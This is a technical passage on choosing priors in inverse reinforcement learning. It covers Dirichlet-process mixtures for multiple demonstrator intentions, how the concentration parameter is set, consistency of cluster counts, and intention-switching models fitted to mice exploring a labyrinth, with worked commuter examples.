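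Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf tested the hierarchical model on random MDPs with one 50-step demonstration per task. It found better policies than a model that assumed a single reward for everybody. Its advantage increased with the number of tasks, while the single-reward model slowly got worse. They generated the tasks from a hierarchy of the same form as the model's, so the test shows how much sharing can help when the model's assumption is true.

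Their reward prior is a Dirichlet distribution, so the states' rewards are non-negative and sum to one. This fixes the scale of the reward, so the rationality parameter can have its own prior and be estimated from the data. In an earlier paper, *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011), Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis combined a gamma prior on the rationality parameter with an independent Beta prior for each state and action. The Dirichlet is more restrictive, because raising one state's reward means lowering others.

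*Bayesian Experience Reuse for Learning from Multiple Demonstrators* (2020) uses one neural network to learn features shared by all the demonstrators. Each demonstrator has separate weights, and a normal-inverse-gamma prior covers both the weights and the amount of noise. Because the features are shared, the learning agent can compare each demonstrator's weights with those of its own task and rely on the closest match.

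### Why a uniform prior is not neutral

A uniform prior is uniform only over the quantity that the analyst chose to write down, so it can imply strong assumptions about behaviour even when it is meant to express ignorance. If the commuter's $\theta$ has a uniform prior between −10 and 10, the bridge share is between 10 and 90 percent only when $\theta$ is between −1.50 and 2.89, which is 22 percent of the range. Before seeing any trips, the analyst has therefore assumed a 78 percent chance that the commuter almost always or almost never takes the bridge. A range of −1 to 1 instead rules out any share above 58 percent, so if the commuter takes the bridge on 8 trips out of 10, the MAP estimate is 1, the upper limit of the range.

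One could instead put a uniform prior on the bridge share. In terms of $\theta$, this prior is bell-shaped and peaks at $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. After 8 trips out of 10, the MAP estimate of $\theta$ is 1.79, which implies a bridge share of 75 percent. With the same prior and data, however, the MAP estimate of the share is 80 percent. The estimates differ because a nonlinear change of variable reshapes the density and moves its peak.

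Changing the units of a feature also changes the prior. Suppose the bridge is one kilometre long and the feature is the distance driven on it. With a standard Gaussian prior on the weight, measuring in kilometres gives the bridge a total reward of 1.37, as before. In units of 100 metres, the feature is 10, so a small weight is enough to explain the trips, and the total is 2.07. In units of 10 kilometres, the total is 0.05. A uniform prior with a fixed range has the same problem. A change of units does not affect the improper flat prior, but that prior has the drawbacks described earlier. Analysts usually rescale all features to a common spread before applying a prior, which at least makes the choice explicit.

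The list of features also matters. In the bakery example, the data determine only the sum of two weights. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* describes this problem more generally. Given any maximum-entropy policy, one can assign any value to each state and construct a reward that produces exactly that policy. The likelihood cannot separate these rewards, so the paper uses priors that favour sparse or low-rank rewards to choose among them. In the bakery example, independent standard Gaussians split the sum equally and raise it from 1.37 to 1.63, because two small weights are more probable under this prior than one large one. Laplace priors leave the sum at 1.54 and allow any split in which neither weight is negative.

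In larger problems, a uniform prior over rewards favours some policies over others. Lazzati and Metelli prove this with a two-state MDP. In the first state, the agent can stay or move permanently to the second, where it chooses between two actions that both keep it there. All four rewards are uniform between −1 and 1, and the agent hardly discounts the future. Staying in the first state is optimal only if its reward is higher than both rewards in the second. This happens a third of the time, because the second state has two chances of a high reward. The two deterministic policies that stay therefore have a probability of one sixth each, and the two that move have one third each, whereas a neutral prior would give each of the four a probability of one quarter.

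Lazzati and Metelli replace the uniform prior with one that makes all deterministic policies equally probable. They limit the values of states and how much worse an action can be than the best one, instead of limiting the rewards. This prior depends on the environment and on the model of the expert, which is odd for a belief about what someone wants. They accept this and treat the prior as a mathematical tool rather than a claim about where the expert's reward came from.

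Predicting behaviour in new environments requires some belief about which goals are plausible, and their prior contains hardly any because it favours no policy. For an optimal expert, the average of all the rewards that fit the demonstrations is, after rescaling, 1 for each action the expert took and 0 for every other action in the states the expert visited. In their simulations, an agent that planned with such averages tried to replay the demonstrated actions in the new environment, which is close to copying the expert.

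Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf offer a compromise in which the analyst states beliefs about behaviour directly, with one prior over policies and another over how far the expert's policy falls short of optimal. Given a policy and a shortfall, the model spreads probability over the rewards that fit both. A policy then gets no extra prior probability for being optimal under a large set of rewards, and the analyst can still favour some rewards within each set.

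A simpler safeguard is to work out what behaviour a prior implies before looking at the data. The standard Gaussian gives only about a 2 percent chance that the commuter takes the bridge on more than 80 percent of trips in the long run. Many people drive the same way to work nearly every day, so an analyst who knows this should use a wider prior.

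## Choosing a prior when demonstrators pursue different goals

When demonstrators pursue different goals, the analyst needs a prior over intentions as well as a prior over rewards. In the simplest case, the analyst knows the possible goals and the reward for each.

### Inferring a destination from part of a route

The Pittsburgh route model fits this case once it has learned drivers' weights on road features, because the destination is then the only unknown on a new trip. Suppose a car has driven from A to B. Let $Z_{B\to d}$ be the total weight of all routes from B to a destination $d$, which is the sum that the backward pass computes. Ziebart and colleagues apply Bayes' theorem to get

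$$p(d \mid \text{path from A to B}) \propto \frac{Z_{B \to d}}{Z_{A \to d}}\; p(d).$$

The fraction is small if the car has moved away from $d$, because the good routes from A are no longer available. The full likelihood also contains the weight of the path from A to B, but that weight cancels because it is the same for every destination.

The route weights show how a start over the bridge can be twice as probable on an office trip as on a gym trip, as in the earlier example. With $\theta = \ln 8$, the routes from home to the office have a total weight of 10, of which the bridge contributes 8. Suppose the routes to the gym have a total weight of 5, of which the bridge contributes 2. A start over the bridge then has a probability of 0.8 on an office trip and 0.4 on a gym trip. If the car takes the ring road instead, the likelihoods are 0.2 and 0.6, and the probability of an office trip falls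 from its prior value of 0.7 to 0.44.

Ziebart and colleagues tested destination prediction on trips that ended at one of five places around Pittsburgh, using the training trips to set the prior. In one of their examples the car heads west, which would be a very inefficient way to reach any of the three eastern destinations. That leaves the two western ones, whose relative probability depends mainly on the prior. Until the roads to those two places diverge, a better route model would not help to tell them apart, but a better prior would, and Ziebart and colleagues suggest making it depend on the time of day.

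The probabilities of the five places on a closed list sum to one, so if someone travels to a sixth place, the model will wrongly attribute the trip to one of the five.

### Why one reward cannot describe two commuters

Now suppose the analyst knows neither the goals nor their rewards. Two commuters make 10 trips each, and one crosses the bridge 9 times while the other crosses it once. Under the path-level maximum-entropy model, fitting each commuter separately gives a weight of $\theta = \ln 18 \approx 2.89$ for the first and $-1.50$ for the second. Pooling the 20 trips gives a bridge share of one half and $\theta = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$, which fits neither commuter. The observed trips are about 1,600 times as probable under the two separate weights as under the pooled weight.

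Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2017), in *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, found the same problem on a simulated five-lane road. They combined 25 demonstrations by an aggressive driver, who cuts in front of other cars, with 25 by an evasive driver, who keeps away from them. A single maximum-entropy reward fitted to all 50 produced driving that was neither aggressive nor evasive.

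The analyst can separate the two commuters only because each makes several choices. Suppose instead that 20 people make one trip each and 10 of them cross the bridge. If half the people cross with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1, a randomly chosen person crosses with probability $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$. A single group with $\theta = 0.69$ gives the same probability, so the two explanations fit equally well however many people the analyst observes. A second trip per person would distinguish them, because 82 percent of people would make the same choice both times if there were two groups, compared with 50 percent if there were one.

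The original commuter's two mornings on the ring road may have been school runs. If the school run happens on 20 percent of mornings and the commuter always takes the bridge otherwise, the probability of a crossing each morning is 0.8, the same as under one intention with $\theta = \ln 8$. Sorting the ten trips into two groups after seeing them makes the fit look perfect only because it leaves out the probability that each trip belongs to its group. To identify the school runs, the analyst needs more evidence about each trip, such as a stop at the school or the day of the week.

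### A mixture with a fixed number of intentions

The standard model for unlabelled demonstrations is a finite mixture. There are $K$ intentions, and intention $k$ has reward parameters $\theta_k$ and a mixing weight $\rho_k$, which is the prior probability that a trajectory comes from it:

$$p(\tau) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \rho_k\, p(\tau \mid \theta_k).$$

The model assumes that each trajectory has one intention from start to finish. This would be wrong for a driver who takes the highway to lunch but changes route when a toll comes into effect, an example from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* (Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, 2015).

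Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, fit the mixture by expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for maximum likelihood when part of the data is missing. Here the missing part is the intention behind each trajectory. The E-step computes the responsibility of each intention for each trajectory $\tau_m$, given the current parameters:

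$$w_{mk} = \frac{\rho_k\, p(\tau_m \mid \theta_k)}{\sum_{j} \rho_j\, p(\tau_m \mid \theta_j)}.$$

The M-step sets $\rho_k$ to the average responsibility of intention $k$ over all the trajectories. It then refits $\theta_k$ by ordinary IRL, with each trajectory's log-likelihood multiplied by its responsibility. For a maximum-entropy model with linear rewards, the gradient is

$$\sum_m w_{mk}\Big(f(\tau_m) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta_k}[f]\Big),$$

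so a trajectory with a responsibility of 0.1 has a tenth of the influence of one that certainly belongs.

For the two commuters, we can treat each person's ten trips as one trajectory and run EM from a poor guess, $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 0$, with equal mixing weights. The first E-step gives intention 1 a responsibility of 0.99 for the commuter who likes the bridge and 0.03 for the other. The M-step then moves $\theta_1$ to 2.66 and $\theta_2$ to $-1.41$, already close to the values from fitting each commuter separately. But if $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ start at the same value, every responsibility is one half, and both parameters move to the pooled value of 0.69 and stay there.

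EM converges only to a nearby optimum, so this matters in practice. Rajasekaran and colleagues report that, even with the correct $K$ of 2, EM often put all their drivers into one group and learned the same compromise reward that a single fit gives.

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested their method on a 5-by-5 grid with puddles. The 12 trajectories came from two experts, one who avoided the puddles on the way to the goal and one who ignored them. The researchers deliberately set $K$, the number of groups, higher than needed, at 5, and EM returned two distinct policies and three copies. It assigned the clear cases correctly and divided the ambiguous trajectories between groups. The duplicates did not make the policies worse, but counting the groups would have suggested five intentions, and the researchers had to identify the two experts by hand.

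In a second test, a person drove a simulated car in four styles, such as avoiding both collisions and the roadside, or colliding with every car. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues set $K$ to 6 and evaluated the mixture on a new stretch of driving by a "student", who avoids collisions but doesn't mind leaving the road. The mixture did better than both a learner that used only the new stretch and one that pooled all the driving as if it had a single purpose.

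Given a new trajectory, the apprentice computes the posterior probability of each intention and plans for the probability-weighted average of the rewards. This is the right way to maximise expected reward, but it assumes that the groups' rewards are on a common scale. If one group merely behaves more consistently than another, its fitted reward weights are larger, so its goals count for more in the average.

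The mixture also leaves $K$ to the analyst, because maximum likelihood never penalises an extra intention.

### From a Dirichlet prior to the Chinese restaurant process

One solution is to put a prior on the mixing weights and let $K$ grow without limit. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the derivation. Start with a finite $K$ and draw the weights $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_K$ from a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one, with every parameter equal to $\alpha/K$. If $M_k$ of the $M$ trajectories have intention $k$, averaging over the unknown weights gives the assignments a probability of

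$$\frac{\prod_{k} c\,(c+1)\cdots(c+M_k-1)}{\alpha\,(\alpha+1)\cdots(\alpha+M-1)},$$

where $c = \alpha/K$ and an intention with no trajectories contributes a factor of 1. Now take one trajectory out, and let $n_k$ be the number of the others with intention $k$. Putting it back into intention $k$ multiplies the numerator by $n_k + \alpha/K$ and the denominator by $M - 1 + \alpha$, so its prior probability of having that intention is

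$$\frac{n_k + \alpha/K}{M - 1 + \alpha}.$$

As $K$ grows, $\alpha/K$ vanishes for any intention that already has trajectories. The empty intentions each get almost nothing, but there are nearly $K$ of them, so together they get $\alpha$. In the limit,

$$p(\text{existing intention } k) = \frac{n_k}{M-1+\alpha}, \qquad p(\text{new intention}) = \frac{\alpha}{M-1+\alpha}.$$

This rule is called the Chinese restaurant process because it resembles customers arriving at a restaurant, where each one joins a table with probability proportional to the number of people already sitting there, or starts a new one. A Dirichlet-process mixture combines this process with a reward prior for each group and a likelihood for each trajectory. The concentration parameter $\alpha$ acts like a number of imaginary trajectories counted in favour of a new intention.

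For the two commuters, the prior probability that they share an intention is $1/(1+\alpha)$, or one half at $\alpha = 1$. The posterior also depends on the reward prior for each group. If that prior makes the bridge share uniform between 0 and 1, the record is about 320 times as probable under two intentions as under one. This is less than the earlier factor of 1,600 because the second group's prior is now spread over many rewards, most of which fit badly. For this reason, the posterior can be higher for fewer groups even when more groups would fit better. Here, though, the posterior probability of two intentions is 0.997 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.76 at $\alpha = 0.01$.

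### One update, and its effect on the rewards

Suppose nine trajectories are already split into groups of 6 and 3, and a tenth arrives. Its likelihood is 0.02 under the first group's reward, 0.10 under the second's, and 0.05 under the reward of a possible new group. With $\alpha = 1$, multiplying each prior weight by the corresponding likelihood gives $6 \times 0.02 = 0.12$, $3 \times 0.10 = 0.30$ and $1 \times 0.05 = 0.05$. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.47, gives the responsibilities.

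| Intention | Trajectories already in it | Likelihood of the tenth | Responsibility, $\alpha = 1$ | Responsibility, $\alpha = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Second | 3 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| New | 0 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

The trajectory fits the first group's reward worst, so that group gets a substantial share at $\alpha = 1$ only because it is large. Raising $\alpha$ to 5 more than triples the responsibility of the new intention, even though the behaviour is the same.

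These responsibilities multiply the reward gradient as in EM, so $\alpha$ affects the inferred rewards as well as the number of groups. Suppose the three members of the second group crossed the bridge on 24 of their 30 trips, which gives $\theta = 2.08$, and the tenth trajectory is another commuter's ten trips with 6 crossings. Refitting the group with the new trips weighted by 0.64 lowers its $\theta$ to 1.87, while a weight of 0.45 lowers it to 1.92. The difference is much larger if the trajectory starts its own group, because that group's maximum-likelihood estimate is $\theta = 1.10$.

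The two main studies of these priors in IRL use the rule a little differently. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* has one algorithm that computes all the responsibilities, uses them as probabilities to draw an intention at random, and deletes any group left empty. Choi and Kim, in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (2012), propose an intention from the prior alone and accept it with a probability that depends on how much better or worse it explains the trajectory than the current one. Both procedures let groups appear and disappear during the calculation.

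### Tests against a fixed number of intentions

Choi and Kim combined the Dirichlet-process prior with the action-level Boltzmann likelihood. They compared the resulting method with EM and with a separate Bayesian fit for each trajectory, and measured the value lost by planning with the inferred reward.

On an 8-by-8 grid with three true rewards, neither EM nor the Dirichlet-process method did much better than separate fits when there were few trajectories, because there was too little data to group them well. With more trajectories, both did better than separate fits, and the Dirichlet-process method did best whether EM was allowed up to 3, 6 or 9 groups.

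Their highway test had three driving styles with three trajectories each, repeated over ten data sets:

| Method | Average value lost | Average number of groups | Value lost on a new trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fit for each trajectory | 0.52 | – | 0.41 |
| EM, at most 3 groups | 4.53 | 2.2 | 4.14 |
| EM, at most 6 groups | 0.89 | 3.1 | 0.82 |
| Dirichlet process, uniform reward prior | 0.35 | 3.3 | 0.32 |
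| Dirichlet process, Gaussian reward prior | 0.36 | 3.1 | 0.30 |

EM did worst when its maximum number of groups was set to the true number of driving styles. It found only 2.2 groups on average, so it often merged different drivers, which Choi and Kim attribute to local optima. Much of the gap between EM and the Dirichlet process therefore comes from how the two methods search for groups, so the table is weaker evidence for the prior than it appears. The comparison with separate fits avoids this problem and shows a moderate gain from grouping.

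In their last test, Choi and Kim recorded four people playing a *Mario Bros* game, three times each. One player collected coins, one killed enemies, one did both, and one hurried past everything. The Dirichlet-process method sorted the games into five groups. It put one of the coin collector's games with those of the player who did both, and put one of the enemy killer's games in a separate group. That group's reward had the same positive weight on killing enemies as the main enemy-killing group's, but a smaller negative weight on coins ($-0.42$ instead of $-1.00$). Players simulated with the two rewards collected almost the same number of coins, 7.85 and 7.55 on average, but differed more in how many enemies they killed. EM did worse than the Dirichlet-process method, even after 100 restarts.

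The Dirichlet process also has the advantage of allowing for new goals. After $M$ trajectories, Choi and Kim's prior for the next one gives each known reward a probability proportional to its group's size and reserves $\alpha/(\alpha+M)$ for a new reward. With ten earlier trajectories and $\alpha = 1$, the probability of a new reward is about 9 percent. EM can only fit a new trajectory with the rewards it already has.

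*Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* replaces the linear rewards with neural networks. All intentions share one network that turns a state's features into more useful ones, and each intention has its own linear function that computes the reward from them. The likelihood is a mixture of maximum-entropy models, one for each intention.

The experiments used the 8-by-8 grid and two 32-by-32 grids where the reward depends on combinations of coloured objects. In the larger grids, each demonstration lasted only 8 steps and came from one of three intentions. With $\alpha = 1$, the method had lower errors than both EM and Choi and Kim's method, especially on the two larger grids. Both baselines assume linear rewards, so the lower errors mostly reflect the method's use of neural networks.

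A separate experiment better isolates the effect of the intention prior. It keeps the same networks but fixes the number of intentions at two or five, while the true number varies from one to six, with 16 demonstrations for each. Error rose whether the fixed number was too low or too high, including when the researchers applied the learned rewards to new random grids. The adaptive versions were less sensitive to the true number. With too few intentions, the model has to combine different goals into one compromise reward. Having too many probably increases error because short demonstrations are split among more rewards, leaving too little data to learn each one. This would explain why spare groups mattered here but not in the puddle grid.

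### Setting the concentration parameter

The same paper varied $\alpha$ with three true intentions and 16 demonstrations of each. Values between 0.5 and 1 gave the lowest errors. Smaller values produced too few intentions and larger values too many.

It is tempting to adopt this range as a default. But consider how many groups the prior alone expects. The first trajectory always starts a group, and after $i$ trajectories the next one starts a new group with probability $\alpha/(\alpha+i)$, so the expected number for $M$ trajectories is

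$$\sum_{i=0}^{M-1} \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + i}.$$

| $\alpha$ | Expected number of groups for 48 trajectories |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 12.3 |

The true number of groups was 3, and the best values of $\alpha$ were those that gave a prior mean of between 2.9 and 4.5 groups. The sweep therefore shows that a roughly correct prior helps when demonstrations are short, but it offers little guidance for a problem with ten intentions. An analyst can also decide how many goals are plausible and then solve the formula for $\alpha$. The result depends on the number of trajectories, $M$, because the expected number of groups grows roughly with the logarithm of $M$. At $\alpha = 1$, the expected number rises from 4.5 for 48 trajectories to 6.8 for 480.

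By contrast, Rajasekaran and colleagues used $\alpha = 3$ for their 50 driving demonstrations and found similar results for values up to 10. Over that range, the expected number of groups under the prior alone rises from 9 to 18. Yet on the simulated road their algorithm started with many groups and settled on the correct two in fewer than 20 iterations, so the demonstrations were informative enough to outweigh the prior's bias toward many groups. Very low values of $\alpha$ made the algorithm more likely to get stuck early on, so in their program $\alpha$ also controls how widely the algorithm explores.

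Values of $\alpha$ also do not transfer between programs because the programs score new intentions differently. A new intention has no trajectories yet, so it has no fitted reward. In principle, its likelihood should be an average over the reward prior, $\int p(\tau \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)\, d\theta$. Choi and Kim and Rajasekaran and colleagues instead draw one reward from the prior, a noisy substitute for the average. The deep method randomly initialises the new intention's network weights and scores the trajectory under the resulting policy, so the initialisation acts as an implicit reward prior.

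The commuters show how much this can matter. Suppose an analyst is deciding whether to create a new group for the trips of the commuter who crossed the bridge 9 times in 10. The likelihood of these trips is 0.0091 when averaged over a uniform prior on the bridge share, but 0.000034, about 270 times lower, when computed at a starting weight of $\theta = 0$. Starting new intentions at zero would therefore have the same effect on this decision as cutting $\alpha$ from 1 to about 0.004. Anyone who reports $\alpha$ should also report how they initialise new rewards.

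### Extra groups that more data do not remove

More demonstrations may not reduce the effect of these choices on the inferred number of groups. Miller and Harrison (2013), in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, analyse data from a mixture with a fixed, finite number of components, using a Dirichlet-process mixture with fixed $\alpha$. They prove that the posterior probability of the correct number does not approach 1 as the amount of data grows without limit.

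If the prior over parameters is continuous, the theorem covers many common distributions, including any discrete family in which at least one outcome is possible under every parameter value. A maximum-entropy model over a finite set of trajectories meets this condition because it gives every trajectory a positive probability whatever the reward.

The cause is that the prior favours very small groups. Given that there are two groups, the probability of sizes $a$ and $M-a$ is proportional to $1/\big(a(M-a)\big)$. For 48 trajectories, this gives a 23 percent chance that one group contains a single trajectory and less than a 1 percent chance of an even split. The total prior odds of splitting off any one trajectory, rather than keeping all $M$ in one group, are $\alpha M/(M-1)$ to 1. Each particular split becomes less probable as $M$ grows, but there are more trajectories to choose from. For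 a thousand commuters who all want the same thing, the prior odds that exactly one has a separate intention, rather than none, are therefore still about $\alpha$ to 1. The likelihood penalises the split, but for a typical trajectory the penalty does not grow with the number of other people, so the probability of a split does not fall to zero as more people are added.

In Miller and Harrison's simulations with four true components, the posterior typically contained four large groups and a few tiny ones. They regard this as a misuse of the model rather than a defect, since Dirichlet-process mixtures are excellent at estimating the overall distribution of the data. The theorem also assumes that the true number of components is finite. If new intentions keep appearing as we observe more people, the number of groups should grow.

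Many researchers ignore the tiny groups. Miller and Harrison note that this might give a consistent count, but that nobody had proved it. For researchers who want to know the number of components, they recommend a finite mixture with an explicit prior on that number. This converges to the true number if the model of each component is correct, but they warn that the count is likely to be badly wrong if it isn't. This is a serious problem for IRL because the model of the expert is always a simplification. A second group may represent a real second goal, or it may only compensate for a feature that the analyst left out.

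Another possible remedy is to put a prior on $\alpha$. *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* (Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can give consistency, although Miller and Harrison had conjectured that inconsistency could still occur. As data accumulate, the posterior for $\alpha$ moves towards zero, which removes the extra groups. Any fixed $\alpha$ still fails in the same settings. Common priors such as a gamma distribution work if they favour small enough values of $\alpha$.

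Their general theorem requires components with bounded ranges that do not overlap, so that no observation could have come from two of them. Goals inferred from behaviour are rarely so distinct. The commuter who dislikes the bridge still crosses it sometimes, and in a maximum-entropy model every trajectory is possible under every intention. A prior on $\alpha$ is a sensible precaution for IRL, but the theorem does not guarantee that the inferred number of goals will be right. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) extends the inconsistency result to further mixture models.

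Small data sets also call for caution. In a second driving test, Rajasekaran and colleagues expected two groups from 50 demonstrations and got five, with 21, 19, 5, 4 and 1 members. They attribute the three small groups to inconsistent behaviour by the controller that generated the demonstrations, and count it as an advantage that these cases did not contaminate the two main rewards. Their explanation is plausible, but a theorem about unlimited data cannot establish whether the small groups are real. Readers can judge the result better if they are given the size of each group and the responsibilities of its members, as well as the number of groups.

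If the analyst doesn't need to know the number of goals, they can avoid groups altogether, for example with the hierarchical reward prior of Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf. Lin and colleagues model chemical reactors that run in several operating modes. They let the policy and reward depend on a hidden context variable $z$ with a prior $p(z)$, and the probability of a trajectory is an average over $z$. Similar modes can then share most of what the model learns, which strict grouping prevents. But $p(z)$ is still a prior over intentions, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that there is often little or no knowledge of what it should be in real plants.

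## Choosing a prior when the goal changes within a demonstration

In 2021, Rosenberg and colleagues let ten water-deprived mice roam a dark labyrinth of 127 nodes for seven hours. A port at one end node gave water at most once every 90 seconds. A thirsty mouse would run to the port, drink, and later run back to the entrance.

A mixture with one intention per trajectory must fit both journeys with one reward. In the corridor between the port and the entrance, the mouse runs inward on the first journey and outward on the second. If the policy depends only on the mouse's position, the best fit gives each direction a probability of one half. The fitted reward then shows no preference for either direction in the corridor, although the mouse had a clear one on each journey. Sorting whole trajectories into groups doesn't help, because every trajectory contains both journeys.

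The analyst therefore needs a prior over sequences of intentions, which says how likely the intention is to change at each step.

### How persistence changes a responsibility

Suppose a mouse has been heading for water and then makes a turn that is five times as probable under the intention of going home. If each step's intention is independent of the last, and the two intentions are equally probable beforehand, the turn belongs to the home intention with probability $5/(5+1) \approx 0.83$. Now suppose instead that an intention continues to the next step with probability 0.95, and that the mouse was certainly seeking water one step earlier. The probability becomes

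$$\frac{0.05 \times 5}{0.05 \times 5 + 0.95 \times 1} \approx 0.21.$$

As in EM, these responsibilities weight the steps when the analyst refits the rewards. Suppose that at one junction the mouse made 18 turns towards the port, all certainly while seeking water, and two isolated turns away from it like the one above. Under the independent prior, the two turns together count as 0.33 of a turn for the water intention, and the Boltzmann model gives a difference in value between the two directions of $\ln(18/0.33) \approx 3.99$. Under the persistent prior, they count as 1.58 turns, and the difference falls to 2.43. The mouse therefore looks less consistent in seeking water under the persistent prior, and there is less evidence for the home reward.

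Later steps also affect the home intention's responsibility for the first turn. It rises from 0.21 to 0.72 if the next two actions are also five times as probable under the home intention, and falls to 0.03 if both are five times as probable under the water intention. This seems right, since a single odd turn is probably a slip, while several in a row probably mean the goal has changed. Under the independent prior, the responsibility is 0.83 in both cases.

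### Weights that drift

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, avoid discrete intentions altogether. They describe the reward at time $t$ as a weighted sum of a few "goal maps" $u_k$, each of which gives a reward to every state, and let the weights follow a Gaussian random walk:

$$r_t(s) = \sum_k \alpha_{k,t}\, u_k(s), \qquad \alpha_{k,t} = \alpha_{k,t-1} + \epsilon_{k,t}, \qquad \epsilon_{k,t} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

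The model uses weights instead of intention probabilities. The weights can be negative and need not sum to one, so a mouse can be somewhat thirsty and somewhat tired at the same time. Larger weights make choices more consistent, so the model can also describe an animal that becomes careless as it tires.

Changing a weight by $\Delta$ in one step lowers the log prior probability by $\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$. In one of their simulations, Ashwood and colleagues set $\sigma = 2^{-3.5} \approx 0.09$. A jump of 1 in a single step then lowers it by 64, while the same change spread evenly over ten steps lowers it by 6.4. The prior therefore makes sudden changes of goal very improbable. Raising $\sigma$ makes jumps more probable, but it also lets the weights fluctuate more at all the other steps.

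The model also uses a single path of weights for all the trajectories, so if one mouse turns for home after 5 seconds and another after 15, it can represent only a gradual change in the average. Ashwood and colleagues therefore first used a clustering algorithm to select trajectories with a similar course. Each update of the fit involves solving the decision problem separately for every time step. A fit to about 4,000 decisions in the labyrinth took 20 minutes on a laptop.

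### A Markov chain over intentions

Hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL), the method of *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, gives each step $t$ one intention $z_t$ out of $K$. The first intention comes from an initial distribution, and each later one depends only on its predecessor, through a matrix $\Lambda$ whose entry $\Lambda_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from intention $i$ to intention $j$. If $\pi_j$ is the Boltzmann policy for intention $j$ and $D_t$ is the record up to step $t$, then

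$$p(z_t = j \mid D_t) \propto \pi_j(a_t \mid s_t) \sum_i \Lambda_{ij}\; p(z_{t-1} = i \mid D_{t-1}).$$

The 0.21 above comes from this formula with 0.95 on the diagonal of $\Lambda$. A second pass runs backward from the end of the record to include the later evidence. The two passes take time proportional to $nK^2$ for $n$ steps, because each step involves a calculation for every pair of intentions. HIQL alternates these passes with updates to $\Lambda$ and the rewards.

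The analyst chooses only the form of this prior, since HIQL estimates $\Lambda$ by maximum likelihood. The estimated intentions may switch rapidly if that fits the data better. But the chain can at least represent persistence, which a Dirichlet-process mixture applied to single steps cannot. Its Chinese restaurant process favours intentions that are common in the whole record, regardless of which was active at the previous step. The HIQL paper notes that such mixtures tend to create redundant intentions and switch rapidly among them. Surana and Srivastava addressed this in 2014 with a nonparametric chain that gives extra weight to staying with the current intention, but it requires a lot of computation.

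Under a Markov chain prior, the probability of switching intentions doesn't depend on how long the current intention has lasted or where the animal is. With a 0.95 chance of staying at each step, an intention lasts 20 steps on average, but a switch is just as probable after 2 steps as after 200, and just as probable in a corridor as at the water port.

### Transitions that depend on place

Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, make the transition depend on the animal's state. Their method, SWIRL, keeps the formula for the chain but replaces $\Lambda_{ij}$ with

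$$P(z_t = j \mid z_{t-1} = i,\, s_{t-1}),$$

so a mouse at the port can be more likely to change its goal than a mouse in a corridor.

SWIRL also uses recent history, but in the rewards and policies instead of the transitions. Each intention's reward can depend on the last $L$ states. With $L = 2$, the reward for arriving at the port can differ from the reward for staying there, which matters when the port gives no more water for 90 seconds. In the labyrinth, the fitted reward under the exploring intention was 1.0 for leaving the port and 0.4 for staying.

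The passes over the record take as much computation as in HIQL, but planning gets harder because the policy must cover every possible history. With 127 nodes there are up to 16,129 two-state histories and 260 million four-state ones, though nearly all the four-state histories are impossible because a mouse can only reach a node from a neighbouring one. Ke and colleagues report 15 to 30 minutes on a data-centre processor for $L = 2$ and two to three hours for $L = 4$.

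SWIRL gives two mice exploring at the same node the same probability of switching to the water intention, even if one drank a minute ago and the other an hour ago. Ke and colleagues suggest that location partly stands in for elapsed time, since a mouse far from the water port has probably been away for a while.

All the methods so far also assume that the animal plans as if its present reward will never change, so they cannot describe a mouse that drinks now because it expects to be thirsty later. The recurrent model has the same limitation.

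### A recurrent network in place of the chain

The *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (PRISM) drops the transition matrix. A recurrent neural network reads the record one step at a time, keeps a running summary of it, and outputs a weight $f_{t,k}$ for each intention. The responsibilities are

$$p(z_t = k \mid D) = \frac{f_{t,k}\, \pi_k(a_t \mid s_t)}{\sum_j f_{t,j}\, \pi_j(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

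Because the summary can include events from far back, PRISM could in principle learn that a mouse gets thirstier with time. Computing the responsibilities takes time proportional to $nK$ and needs no backward pass. The labyrinth fit took about five minutes on a laptop's graphics processor.

The formula is fast because it treats the intentions at different steps as independent once the network has produced its weights. Later turns therefore cannot directly revise an earlier responsibility, as they did when they raised one from 0.21 to 0.72. The model also cannot represent uncertainty about when a single switch happened. If the network gives two intentions equal weight for ten steps, the model treats each step as a separate coin flip, whereas a chain could represent one switch at an unknown time.

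For the labyrinth, the researchers added two penalties on changes in the network's output from one step to the next, which they describe as "discriminative regularizers rather than a probabilistic prior over intention sequences". An L2 penalty on reward weights is equivalent to a Gaussian prior on those weights, but these penalties apply to the network's outputs for a particular record, and one of them is itself weighted by the responsibilities. They do not assign a probability to any sequence of intentions, so we cannot use them in Bayes' theorem to compare a record with one switch to a record with three.

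The network's weights $f_{t,k}$ are not quite prior probabilities either. In the labyrinth, the input at each step includes the action taken at that step, so the action affects each weight before the formula multiplies that weight by the action's likelihood.

### A gridworld with a hidden counter

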